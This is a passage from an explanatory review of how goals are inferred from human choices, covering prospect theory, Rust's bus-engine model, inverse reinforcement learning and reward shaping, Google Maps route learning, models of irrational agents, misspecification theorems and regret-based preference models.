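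They asked 30 people to imagine approaching a yellow light while returning a rental car. Running a red light would cost $500, while stopping would make them late and incur a different fine. Most people stopped even when the light had only a 5% chance of turning red, although accelerating was then cheaper on average. The logit model cannot predict this for any β, because it never gives the option with the lower average reward more than a 50% chance. Prospect theory fitted these choices much better. When the light had a 95% chance of turning red, stopping was cheaper on average and the two models did equally well.

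In a second task, people built a tower of cups with a robot arm. A stable tower earned 20 points. An unstable one earned 105 but collapsed 80% of the time, so it averaged 21. Most of the 50 people in an online survey chose the stable tower, and the ten people who worked with a real robot chose it in 75% of trials. When the robot used the logit model, it predicted that they would build the unstable tower and often reached for the cup they wanted. They finished faster, and the robot's arm travelled a shorter distance, when it used the prospect-theory model.

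These results are good evidence against the logit model with average rewards, but weaker evidence for prospect theory as a whole. The richer model has several more adjustable parameters, and Kwon and colleagues warn that it could overfit when data are scarce. In the cup task, diminishing sensitivity alone would explain a preference for the stable tower. With the 1992 exponent and undistorted probabilities, the stable tower has a value of 14 and the unstable one 12. Adding the 1992 probability weighting treats the 20% chance of success as 26%, which raises the unstable tower's value to 15.7 and reverses the prediction. If people treat the guaranteed 20 points as their reference point, a collapse becomes a loss and the same parameters again predict a preference for the stable tower. So even for choices between points, a robot could not safely use the 1992 values without knowing which reference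 point people use.

This approach also requires knowing the rewards and probabilities a person faces, which is easier in a task with cups than in open-ended conversation. The studies with people covered only single decisions, but Kwon and colleagues found in a simulated grid world that the prospect-theory model also predicted sequences of actions more accurately.

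## Inferring goals from sequences of decisions

Many choices make sense only when considered together with what follows them. A driver who turns into a slow side street may be avoiding a jam ten minutes ahead, but anyone who looked only at that turn would infer that the driver likes slow streets. To infer goals from a sequence of decisions, a model has to describe how people look ahead. Economists built such a model in the 1980s, and AI researchers later arrived at almost the same one from a different starting point.

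### The bus manager

Harold Zurcher ran maintenance for the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Every month he decided, for each bus, whether to keep the engine or replace it. A replacement cost about $7,500 on the buses bought in 1975 and $9,500 on newer ones, but waiting too long risked a breakdown. Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, used ten years of records on 104 buses to infer how Zurcher weighed these costs. His model, the founding example of what economists call dynamic discrete choice, has five parts:

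- The state is the engine's mileage since its last replacement.
- The action is to keep the engine or replace it.
- The payoff is minus the month's costs. Running costs rise with mileage and include the goodwill of passengers whose bus breaks down. Replacing the engine adds a fixed cost and resets the mileage to zero.
- The private shock is anything else Zurcher knew about that bus that month, such as how the engine sounded.
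- The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of next month's payoff relative to this month's.

Without the shock, the best plan would be to replace every engine at the same mileage, but Zurcher's replacements ranged from 82,400 to 387,300 miles. The usual fix was to add a random error to the model's prediction. Rust thought this inconsistent, because it assumes that a manager plans perfectly and then departs from his plan at random. Rust instead made the shock part of the planning problem. Zurcher sees this month's shock before he decides and knows that later months will bring new ones.

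If the shocks are independent and follow the Gumbel curve, Zurcher's choices follow the logit formula, with a long-run value Q in place of the immediate payoff r. With β set to 1,

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × average of V(next state),

P(a in state s) = e^(Q(s, a)) / (sum of e^Q over all actions in s),

V(s) = log(sum of e^Q over all actions in s).

V(s) is the expected value of being in state s and choosing well from then on. Q and V depend on each other, so a computer starts from a guess and recalculates both until they stop changing. Rust's program did this for each trial set of costs, then adjusted the costs to make Zurcher's actual decisions more probable. With 90 bands of mileage, each trial took about four minutes on an IBM PC.

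A smaller example shows how looking ahead changes decisions. Suppose an engine is either new or worn. Running a new engine for a month costs nothing but leaves it worn, and running a worn one costs 2. Replacing an engine costs 3, keeps the bus off the road for the month and provides a new engine for the next. A manager with γ = 0 compares only this month's costs and replaces a worn engine 27% of the time. With γ = 0.9, he also values starting next month with a new engine, and replaces a worn one 55% of the time.

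### Inverse reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning needs a reward to maximise, but nobody knows how to write one down for tasks such as driving well. In 2000 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed the reverse problem of finding the reward that someone's behaviour maximises, which they called inverse reinforcement learning. They hoped to model how people and animals learn, and to obtain rewards for training machines. Rust had already described his own task as an "inverse" problem in a footnote.

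One earlier approach looked for a reward under which the expert's behaviour beats every alternative by a clear margin. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of both fields, Rawat and Rust (2026) explain that researchers moved away from this approach because real demonstrations are noisy, sometimes poor, and depend on things the model leaves out. Many patterns of behaviour can match an expert's on average, for example by covering the same distance on motorways. In 2008, Brian Ziebart and colleagues proposed choosing the most random of these patterns, to avoid assuming anything the data don't require.

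The measure of randomness is entropy, −Σ q(a) log q(a), where q(a) is the probability of action a. It is zero when one action is certain and 0.69 for an even choice between two. Ziebart's principle leads to the same behaviour as a chooser who receives the entropy as a bonus at every step, and so picks the probabilities that maximise

Σ q(a) Q(s, a) − Σ q(a) log q(a).

A small increase in q(a) changes this total at the rate Q(s, a) − log q(a) − 1. At the best q, this rate must be the same for all actions, since otherwise the chooser could increase the total by shifting probability from one action to another. So log q(a) equals Q(s, a) plus a constant, which makes q(a) proportional to e^(Q(s, a)). This is the logit formula again, which machine-learning researchers call softmax. Putting these probabilities back into the total gives log(sum of e^Q), which is V in Rust's model. *A Lecture Note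 on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) derives both models in full and concludes that no record of states and actions can distinguish them.

The two fields explain the randomness differently. If two actions have the same Q, V is higher than Q by 0.69. Economists interpret this difference as the person's average gain from choosing the action with the better private shock. In Ziebart's model, it is an entropy bonus for randomising, but Rawat and Rust doubt that people care about entropy for its own sake.

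The explanation for randomness in a person's choices matters when a machine acts on their behalf. Suppose one action has a Q of 1 and another a Q of 0, and the person picks the first 73% of the time. A machine that always picked the first would get 1 on average. If the economists are right that the person uses information the machine lacks, the person gets 1.31 on average, and the machine should leave the choice to them. If the randomness does the person no good, they get only 0.73 on average, and the machine should take over.

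### Many rewards for the same behaviour

Someone who always takes the best action reveals little about their reward. A reward of zero everywhere makes all actions equally good, so it is consistent with anything they do. Softmax choices reveal more, because the log odds between two actions equal the difference in their Q-values, but they still don't determine the reward. In the engine example, the analyst has to find four payoffs from two frequencies, how often the manager replaces new engines and how often he replaces worn ones.

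In 1999 Ng and colleagues described a way to change a reward without changing the behaviour it leads to, known as potential-based shaping. Assign any number h(s) to each state, and replace each payoff with

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × average of h(next state) − h(s).

With γ = 0.9, h = 0 for a new engine and h = −2 for a worn one, the payoffs in the engine example become:

| Engine and action | Original payoff | Reshaped payoff |
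|---|---|---|
| New, keep | 0 | −1.8 |
| New, replace | −3 | −3 |
| Worn, keep | −2 | −1.8 |
| Worn, replace | −3 | −1 |

In the original version, a worn engine is expensive to run. In the reshaped version, it costs no more to run than a new one but is cheap to replace. Yet a manager with either set of payoffs replaces worn engines 55% of the time and new ones 14% of the time.

Two plans for a worn engine, both of which leave it worn after two months, illustrate why. In the original version, replacing it now and running the new one next month is worth −3, and keeping it for both months is worth −2 − 0.9 × 2 = −3.8. In the reshaped version, the plans are worth −2.62 and −3.42, so the gap is 0.8 in both versions. Reshaping adds each future state's h one month and subtracts it the next, and discounting makes the two amounts cancel. Only the h of the starting state remains, and it is the same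 for every plan. van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) note in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that the converse also holds: if γ and the scale of utility are known, every reward that produces the same softmax behaviour is a reshaped version of the true one.

If the discount factor γ is unknown, the ambiguity is larger. Suppose an analyst uses the logarithm of each choice probability as its payoff. The probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the value V of every state is log 1 = 0. The future then has no influence on the choice, and these payoffs reproduce the observed behaviour for any γ. A manager who ignored the future could therefore act exactly like one who planned years ahead.

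Rust tested whether Zurcher ignored future costs (γ = 0) or weighed them almost as heavily as present ones (a monthly γ of 0.9999, which gives a cost ten years away 99% of its full weight). He concluded that the data clearly rejected γ = 0, but the evidence was weaker than that. For the 1975 buses, a manager who ignored the future would produce a result at least this strong about 5% of the time. Ferrall (2021), in *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, found errors in how Rust had processed the mileage data and corrected the figure to 8%. In the published version (2023), which covers all six of Rust's main tests, he reports essentially the same p-values as Rust. The evidence also depended on assuming a simple relationship between mileage and running costs, in this case a straight line. With a separate cost for each mileage, any γ would have fitted equally well.

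Economists usually take γ as known and fix the payoff of one action, called the anchor action, in each state. If the analyst knows that replacing an engine costs 3 whether it is new or worn, h has to be zero in both states and only the original payoffs remain. The analyst cannot test this assumption using the observed choices, because an analyst who believed that replacing a worn engine cost 1 would recover the reshaped payoffs, and the model would fit just as well.

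Some settings have a natural anchor. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study of serialised fiction by Peter Lee, K. Sudhir and Tong Wang, in which a reader who stops reading gets a payoff of zero from then on. A known price can also fix the scale of utility, which choices alone leave open. Rust estimated that replacing an engine in the 1975 buses cost 10.1 units, and that monthly running costs rose by 0.0023 units for every 5,000 miles. If Zurcher's only replacement cost was the $7,500 for the engine, a unit is worth about $750, and each 5,000 miles adds about $1.70 to a bus's monthly costs. An annotator's choice between two chatbot answers involves no price that could fix the scale in this way.

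### When the ambiguity matters

An analyst who only wants to predict or imitate behaviour in the same environment can use any of the equivalent rewards. Any of them can also be used to compare two plans, as long as γ is right, because reshaping changes the value of both plans by the same amount. Both sets of payoffs in the table also predict the same response to some changes, such as the city paying the bus company 1 for each replacement. But they can predict different responses to a 10% rise in the cost of replacements, which for a worn engine adds 0.3 to the original cost but only 0.1 to the reshaped one.

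The original and reshaped payoffs also predict different behaviour when the results of actions change. Suppose the supplier begins to deliver engines that are already worn. Replacing a worn engine now brings no future benefit, so the manager compares only this month's payoffs. He replaces a worn engine 27% of the time with the original payoffs and 69% of the time with the reshaped ones. The analyst could not have told from the earlier data which figure to expect. Observing the manager under the new supplier would show which is correct, and Rawat and Rust cite a proof that two environments are enough to determine rewards up to a constant, if the results of actions differ enough between them.

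Machine-learning researchers have met this problem with robots. Justin Fu and colleagues (2018) disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot after training. An earlier imitation method, whose learned signal mixed the goal with the way the original body moved, failed completely. Fu's method learns a reward separately from a shaping term and keeps only the reward, which the disabled robot then used to learn to crawl. The proof that this method recovers the true reward assumes that every action has a predictable result and that the reward depends only on the state. It would not apply to Zurcher, because his payoffs depended on his actions.

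### Google Maps

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning, Google's work on route suggestions. The states are about 200 million road segments, and the actions are the turns between them. Every segment has a negative reward that depends on predicted travel time, distance, surface and road type, among other things. Rewards are not discounted, and the trip ends at the destination. The researchers took two weeks of trips that people had made while using Maps for navigation, removed those with loops or poor GPS data, and split the rest by date. They trained on 110 million trips and tested on 10 million.

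Ziebart's method considers every route to the destination, which is slow on a network of this size. The researchers assumed instead that drivers weigh all routes for a limited number of steps and follow the single best route after that. Ten steps gave the most accurate suggestions in their tests, and training was 70% faster than with Ziebart's method. They also divided the world into regions and trained a separate reward model for each.

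Their main measure was how often the suggested route exactly matched the one the person took. They compared the learned reward with the fastest route and with Google's existing system, which adds hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads.

| Route suggested | Driving, worldwide | Driving, nine test areas | Two-wheelers, nine test areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest | 38.9% | 40.3% | 45.1% |
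| Fastest, with hand-tuned penalties | 42.8% | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| Best under the learned reward | 49.6% | 50.3% | 55.6% |

Google's headline figures are relative gains over the hand-tuned system of 16% for cars and 24% for mopeds and other two-wheelers. They measure agreement with the routes people took, which were not necessarily the best ones. Many drivers were probably following the old system's directions when Google recorded their trips. This should favour the old system in the comparison, but it also means the learned reward partly reflects Google's earlier suggestions. *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023) also reports improvements in live experiments with users, but gives no figures.

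The choice of inverse reinforcement learning method made little difference: the new method was 0.4% more accurate than the next best for cars and 0.2% for two-wheelers. The form of the reward mattered more. In the nine test areas, a neural network that used only road features matched 46.3% of car trips, while a reward with a separate number for each link in the road network matched 49.3%. Combining the two gave the 50.3% in the table. The separate numbers account for nearly all of the full model's 360 million parameters.

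Some of those numbers correct mistakes in the map and have little to do with what drivers like. In Nottingham, Google's data marked a road as private because it had a gate, so the old system sent drivers on a long detour. The gate is almost never closed, and people drove through it, so the model learned to give that road a high reward, as if drivers liked it. If someone started closing the gate, the high reward would still send drivers there until Google retrained the model.

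Route planning suits this kind of inference unusually well. Without discounting, reshaping the reward changes the total for every route between two places by the same amount, so the best route stays the same whatever the destination. Roads also lead to the same places every day. A new bypass would be harder to handle, because there would be no past trips from which to learn its separate reward.

### Combining the two traditions

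Rust could recalculate the value of every state because he had only 90 of them. With ten variables that each take 20 values, there would be about 10 trillion states. Inverse reinforcement learning handles such problems with neural networks, but many of its methods produce any reward that fits the decisions. Recent work tries to find one particular reward, as economists aim to, in problems of this size.

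Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2026), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL and Dynamic Discrete Choice Model*, train a neural network to predict Q directly from records of states, actions and next states. For each record, the penalty is −log of the probability that softmax gives to the chosen action. If the person chose the anchor action, whose payoff is known, the algorithm adds

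(Q(s, a) − r(s, a) − γ × V(next state))².

The log term alone would only teach the network to copy the behaviour. The squared term ties Q to a known payoff, from which the analyst can work out all the others. But because the next state is partly random, even the correct Q leaves some squared error, which the network could reduce by learning an incorrect Q. A second network therefore estimates the average future value, and the algorithm subtracts the part of the error that comes from randomness.

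Kang and colleagues prove that training reaches the true Q as data and computing time grow. In simulations of Rust's bus problem, including versions with very many states, their method matched or beat existing methods. The simulated choices followed the softmax rule and the anchor was correct, so these tests show that the method can solve the equations at scale, but they don't test whether the equations describe how people choose.

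Karun Adusumilli and Dita Eckardt (2025) start from an older shortcut in economics, which is to estimate choice probabilities first and use them to work out future values. They calculate those values with temporal-difference learning, a reinforcement learning technique that updates the estimated value of a state using the state that followed it. Like Kang and colleagues, they don't need a model of how states change. They then limit the effect of errors in the estimated values, much as Kallus's orthogonalised method does.

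van der Laan and colleagues add confidence intervals, which flexible methods for inferring rewards have generally lacked. For comparing two policies in the same environment, they use the log of the choice probabilities as the payoff, so they need no anchor. To estimate the payoffs themselves, they fix the average payoff in each state under some reference policy, which is more general than fixing one action. Their intervals allow for errors in estimating both the choice probabilities and the way states change, but not for a wrong γ or a wrong reference.

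Some evidence suggests that models of this kind can predict behaviour under new conditions. Rawat and Rust cite two studies, one of them the work on serialised fiction, in which a model fitted to the control group of a field experiment accurately predicted how the treated group would respond. But they point out that even the methods without an explicit model of the world assume that people know how their actions affect it. If Zurcher had believed that new engines lasted longer than they did, he would have replaced worn ones more often, and all these methods would have overestimated how costly he found worn engines.

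## Inferring goals from people who make mistakes

Rust's and Ziebart's models treat people as good planners whose choices vary for reasons the analyst can't see. But people also make the same mistakes over and over. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict every cigarette and still be wrong about what this person wants. To avoid that error, an analyst needs to infer the person's mistakes as well as their goals, usually from behaviour alone.

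### A procrastinator who seems to like delay

Suppose Tom has to fill in a tax form every month. It takes four hours on a Saturday, when a helpline is open, and six on a Sunday. Each hour lowers his utility by 1 unit, yet he usually does the form on Sunday.

One explanation is hyperbolic discounting, in which people divide a cost or benefit that is d days away by 1 + kd, where k measures their impatience. With k = 1, six hours of work tomorrow feel like three hours today. On Saturday Tom therefore compares four hours now with what feels like three, and with β = 1 he puts the form off 73% of the time. On the Monday before, Saturday's four hours feel like 4/6 = 0.67 hours and Sunday's six feel like 6/7 = 0.86 hours, so he would rather do the form on Saturday. A constant discount factor γ never produces this reversal, because it shrinks a cost by the same proportion for every extra day of waiting.

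An analyst who assumes that Tom plans well and barely discounts a single day has to explain the 73% in another way. The analyst would infer from it that Tom values Sunday 1 more than Saturday, even though the form takes two hours longer on Sunday, so delay itself must be worth 3 to him. The analyst would conclude that Tom likes putting things off. An assistant that acted on this conclusion would schedule the form for Sundays, and Tom would spend two extra hours on it each month.

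The analyst could ask Tom on Monday to book a day. He would tend to book Sunday if he liked delay, and Saturday if he were a hyperbolic discounter. But calling Sunday a mistake also requires the analyst to favour Tom's preference on Monday over his preference on Saturday, and no record of his choices can justify that.

Evans and colleagues wrote a program that compares such explanations. Each explanation combines a person's utilities, impatience, random error and beliefs about the world, and specifies whether the person foresees their own impatience. In the researchers' example, a naive person sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, which passes a doughnut shop, and goes into the shop. A sophisticated person expects to give in and takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

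In one test, somebody ate at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once, after taking the long route. The program put the probability that this person preferred the café at 59%, while a model without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for doughnuts. The researchers also asked 50 people which the person preferred, and 27 of them (54%) said the café. That is too close to an even split to support the program much, and people's guesses can't prove what somebody else wants.

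If the long route also leads to a noodle shop that has closed, the person may instead have wanted noodles and not known about the closure. People who had no other information about the walkers suggested false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation, and the same three explanations came out as most plausible in the program's results as in theirs. However, the program could choose only among the kinds of mistake that its designers had included.

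### Opposite goals, same behaviour

With enough data, an analyst might hope to work out both the goals and the mistakes without such a list. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this is impossible. They divide a person into a reward R and a planner, which is the rule that turns a reward into behaviour and contains all the person's mistakes. They also assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, which is more than any dataset could show. Three very different people could still behave identically:

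- A rational person has reward R and always does what is best for it.
- A perverse person has reward −R and always does what is worst for it.
- A person with no goal follows the same rule as the other two, whatever the reward.

The last planner is compatible with every reward, so behaviour alone cannot rule any out. This ambiguity is worse than the ambiguity about a rational person's reward, which an observer can reduce by watching them in new environments. New environments don't help here, because the perverse person and the person with no goal would still act just like the rational one.

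A machine trying to help such a person could not limit the damage by being cautious. Whatever it did, some reward consistent with the person's behaviour would make the machine's loss at least half the worst possible loss.

### Why simplicity does not help

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a full description of the planner and the reward.

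Suppose the shortest program that reproduces a person's behaviour has a million characters. An explanation of that behaviour is a program that describes a planner and a reward, and it also reproduces the behaviour once it includes an instruction to run the planner on the reward. If that instruction takes 50 characters, no explanation can be shorter than 999,950 characters. The explanation with no goal needs only the behaviour program and a short note that the reward is zero, so it is almost as short as possible. The perverse version of any explanation adds only two minus signs, so it is about as long as the original.

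The true explanation is probably longer than these, because it has to include how strong each bias is and when it applies. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann offer only qualitative arguments that the true explanation is longer, and they call this a conjecture. But even without the conjecture, simplicity cannot distinguish a person's reward from its exact opposite.

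Their argument depends on the programming language. In a language that abbreviated the true explanation to a single character, that explanation would be the simplest, but the language's designer would already need to know it. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem either.

### What an observer has to assume

The theorem holds even though nobody is perfectly perverse, because people's behaviour alone cannot establish that assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative. They point out that people constantly judge what others want and often agree, so people must share some normative assumptions. They conclude that a machine needs some too.

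Evidence about how people reach decisions may also help reveal their goals. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and have inferred from his confidence that his hand is better. She takes the same action in both cases, but her reasoning differs. An observer who could follow that reasoning might tell which goal she had, but would first need to know which signals in her brain represent the cards and which represent Bob's confidence.

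Asking Alice what she wants is easier, but her answer is also behaviour, and it helps only if people usually tell the truth about what they want. That is another normative assumption, though most people would accept it.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested how well people's biases can be learned from a few assumptions in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They simulated 12 kinds of people moving around small grid worlds, including hyperbolic discounters and people who misjudged their chance of slipping. They then trained a neural network to imitate how each kind of person planned, assuming that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. One version also trained on tasks where the person's reward was given. Another started as an optimal planner and was adjusted from there.

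The table shows the reward a machine would earn by pursuing the inferred goals, as a percentage of the maximum. The last column shows how often each method predicted a naive hyperbolic discounter's moves after the researchers rearranged the walls.

| Model of the person | Reward, all 12 kinds | Reward, naive discounter | Moves predicted, naive discounter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed optimal | 67.0 | 86.4 | 60.1 |
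| Assumed optimal with random error | 79.7 | 74.4 | 59.4 |
| Learned, with some rewards known | 89.5 | 91.1 | 58.6 |
| Learned, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4 | 87.5 | 61.8 |
| Learned, with neither | 2.6 | 2.6 | 71.1 |

The last row is what we would expect from the theorem. With neither extra assumption, the network predicted moves better than any other method but learned almost nothing about goals. The two versions with an extra assumption did well on average, but the network could only approximate planning. When the person acted optimally, the researchers recovered 98% of the possible reward with an exact planner and about 87% with the network. They concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning people's biases.

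Tom's case shows a risk in assuming that people are nearly rational. He is acting rationally if he likes delay, but making a mistake most Saturdays if he is impatient. An analyst who assumes near-rationality therefore favours the wrong explanation, that Tom likes delay, unless the analyst also assumes that few people enjoy delay for its own sake.

### How wrong the model can be

Any model of human mistakes will be wrong in some ways. Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. The student misjudged how long the work would take, but an analyst who blamed hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night. A machine acting on that conclusion might delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

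Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a small error in a model of human behaviour can, in the worst case, lead to a large error about the reward. When actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel, the researchers can take any set of recorded actions and construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes but wants something very different. This person has quirks only at the recorded actions, so Hong and colleagues think the case is unlikely to arise in practice.

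Their main theorem excludes such people. It describes the reward by a list of parameters and shows that

average squared error in the parameters ≤ (2/c) × error in the model of the person.

The model's error is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real choice probabilities and the assumed ones, the same measure that RLHF uses for drift. The number c measures how sharply the log-probability of an action curves as the parameters change. If c is positive and a single reward fits the data best, halving the model's error halves the upper bound on the squared error in the reward.

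That limit can still be too loose to be useful. Suppose a person with a γ of 0.98 chooses between two actions with payoffs between −1 and 1, and the analyst assumes a γ of 0.99. Hong and colleagues' formula for impatience then guarantees only that the error in the model is at most 200. An analyst who ignored the data and predicted an even split between the two actions would have an error of at most 0.69.

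Their experiments were more encouraging. Ten people played Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad, and often crashed because they did not allow for gravity. As the researchers changed the assumed model step by step from a near-optimal player to an imitation of these people, the inferred goal became steadily more accurate. Inferring the goal was unusually easy in one respect, because the only unknown part was the pad's horizontal position.

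Skalse and Abate (2024) reach a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They prove that even a tiny error in the discount factor γ can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. Their proof allows the reward to be any function of what happens, and treats two rewards as similar only if they rank plans in a similar order.

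Suppose a driver can reach a destination directly or by a two-step detour. We then raise the payoff of the detour's first step by 900 and lower that of its second step by 1,000. For a driver with γ = 0.9, these changes cancel, so the driver behaves the same way. For a machine with γ = 0.89, they make the detour 10 more attractive. We therefore cannot tell from the driver's choices which reward is correct, but the machine may take a different route depending on which one it uses. This is the reshaping from the engine example with much larger numbers, and increasing them further can make the discrepancy arbitrarily large.

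Errors about a person's beliefs have a similar effect. If someone thinks an action leads to outcomes A and B equally often, a reward of +10 for A and −10 for B leads to the same behaviour as the reverse. But if A actually happens 60% of the time, the action is worth +2 under the first reward and −2 under the second. An error in β, by contrast, does no harm when the analyst is studying a single person. Skalse and Abate (2023) had already shown in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that it changes the scale of the reward but not how the reward ranks plans.

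The two groups' results are compatible because they make different assumptions. Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward fits best, which rules out the reshaped rewards in Skalse and Abate's example. Reshaping also violates the condition on c, because if a change in the reward has no effect on behaviour, the log-probabilities do not curve in that direction, so c is zero and the theorem gives no limit. The groups also measure error differently, which matters because rewards of +0.01 and −0.01 for the same outcome are numerically close but lead to opposite plans. Hong and colleagues' limit applies to the average over possible datasets, while Skalse and Abate want a guarantee that holds for every reward.

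Which result is more relevant depends on how much the analyst knows about the goal in advance. Hong and colleagues' theorem suits problems like the landing pad, where the goal has a known form and few unknown parts. A neural network that can assign any payoff to any situation is closer to Skalse and Abate's setting. Economists' anchor actions can help here because they rule out reshaping, so a small error in γ causes only a small error in the payoffs as long as the anchor is correct. Skalse and Abate also suggest restricting the possible rewards, but warn that the true reward must remain among them.

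### When mistakes are informative

An analyst who knows what kind of mistake a person makes can use it to help infer their goals. A perfectly rational Tom would do his form on Saturday whether Sunday would take five hours or fifty. An impatient Tom, with k = 1 and no random error, does it on Saturday only if Sunday would take more than eight hours. Someone who knew about his impatience but not about the helpline could therefore learn from his choice roughly how much worse Sunday is.

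In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found the same effect in simulations. In one example, a driver who plans far ahead merges and stays in lane whether or not they like speed. A short-sighted driver starts to overtake if they like speed and stays in lane if they prefer to go slowly, so a robot that knows the driver is short-sighted can tell what they want. The researchers also tested a range of biases in small random environments. At its most helpful strength, every bias except a form of loss aversion made rewards easier to infer than perfect rationality did. Because people's biases may not have those strengths, the result doesn't show that their actual biases would help.

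The robot's model of the person also had to include the bias. When the robot treated a systematic bias as random error, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial beliefs. Modelling the right type of bias, even without its exact strength, was still better than assuming random error.

In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that the behaviour of hyperbolic discounters generally contains too little information to identify the plan that would be best for them, even with a correct model of how they choose.

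### People who misunderstand the situation

Some mistakes come from overlooking an option rather than from how people plan. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, imagine a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy design caught their eye. The shopper never noticed a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

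In simulations, the harm from such errors depended on which options the robot got wrong. Some errors made no difference on average because they helped about as often as they hurt. The worst errors occurred when the person had not considered the best option and the robot had also overlooked some of the options they did consider. In the extreme case, the person's choice looked like the worst possible one for their true reward, so the robot inferred the opposite reward.

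False beliefs also affect the kinds of feedback that developers use to train AI systems. In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026) ran a randomised trial with 211 people who gave feedback on movement through a grid world. They first taught participants how the world worked, then used written instructions to change that understanding. Participants' beliefs about the world influenced their feedback when they compared two routes, corrected a route or decided whether to switch the system off.

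Because the trial was randomised, it is good evidence that the instructions changed the feedback. We need a further assumption to conclude that they did so by changing beliefs, since instructions might also hint at which answers the researchers want. But beliefs could also matter outside a grid world. Suppose annotators wrongly think that a safe medicine is dangerous and reject chatbot answers that recommend it. Even if they only want patients to recover, the reward model will learn to score those answers lower.

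## Testing how people compare two options

People who train robots and game-playing programs often compare short clips of behaviour instead of whole tasks. A choice between two clips doesn't reveal what the person based it on, so most algorithms assume that people add up the reward in each clip. Researchers can test this by teaching people a task with known rewards and then seeing which clips they choose.

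### Total reward or regret

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, compared this assumption with an alternative. In the usual account, people compare the total reward R collected in each clip:

P(clip 1 over clip 2) = σ(R₁ − R₂).

In the alternative, they compare regret, which is how far a clip falls short of the best available behaviour. Let V(s) be the most reward anyone could still collect from state s. If actions have predictable results, then

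regret = V(start) − (R + V(end)),

P(clip 1 over clip 2) = σ(regret₂ − regret₁).

Suppose two clips show a delivery van leaving the same crossroads. In the first, the van collects 2 points and stops in a dead end, where it can earn nothing more. In the second, it collects nothing but stops beside a goal worth 10 points. The best plan from the crossroads earns 10, so the first clip has a regret of 10 − (2 + 0) = 8 and the second a regret of 10 − (0 + 10) = 0. People should choose the first clip 88% of the time if they judge by total reward, but almost always choose the second if they judge by regret.

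The accounts also treat luck differently. A winning lottery ticket brings a large reward, but buying it was still a bad bet. When chance affects results, Knox and colleagues calculate regret from the expected value of each action, so a lucky draw doesn't reduce the regret.

The researchers taught workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to drive a van around a grid. Each move cost $1 or $2, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. Reaching the destination earned $50, and hitting a sheep cost $50 and ended the trip. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After excluding people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 choices from 50 people.

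Regret predicted these choices better than total reward did. The researchers scored both accounts with the penalty used to train reward models, under which always predicting an even split scores 0.69. Total reward scored 0.62 and regret scored 0.57. These scores correspond to giving a typical choice a probability of 54% and 57%, so neither account predicted people well. One reason is that participants could also call two clips equally good, and no prediction can score below 0.69 on those answers.

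The regret account also needed less data to learn a reward that led to near-optimal driving. With large training sets, the total-reward account succeeded too, but only because the researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons to help it. Without that batch, the total-reward account led to worse driving than moving the van at random.

Total reward performed poorly because choices between clips of equal length stay the same if every move earns an extra $2. In a task that ends at a destination, that $2 can turn a $1 loss per move into a $1 gain, so the van stays away from the destination for ever instead of hurrying to it. The second batch helped because some of its clips ended early, so some pairs had clips of different lengths.

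Knox and colleagues prove that if people choose based on regret, unlimited choices would always be enough to find a reward that leads to the same best behaviour as the true reward. They wouldn't be enough to identify the true reward itself, because reshaping it, as in the bus-engine example, leaves regret unchanged.

The same group's *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people judge clips by regret but the developer assumes they judge by total reward. A clip's regret is the sum of the regrets of its actions, so the algorithm learns how bad each action was and treats the result as a reward. In the example, the van would learn a penalty for turning towards the dead end. If someone later opened the road at the far end, the penalty would remain, even if the road now led to a better goal.

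The regret account assumes that people recognise the best behaviour when they see it. The researchers made the best route hard to work out, and regret still predicted choices better. But participants had learned the exact value of everything on the grid, which annotators of real AI systems cannot do.

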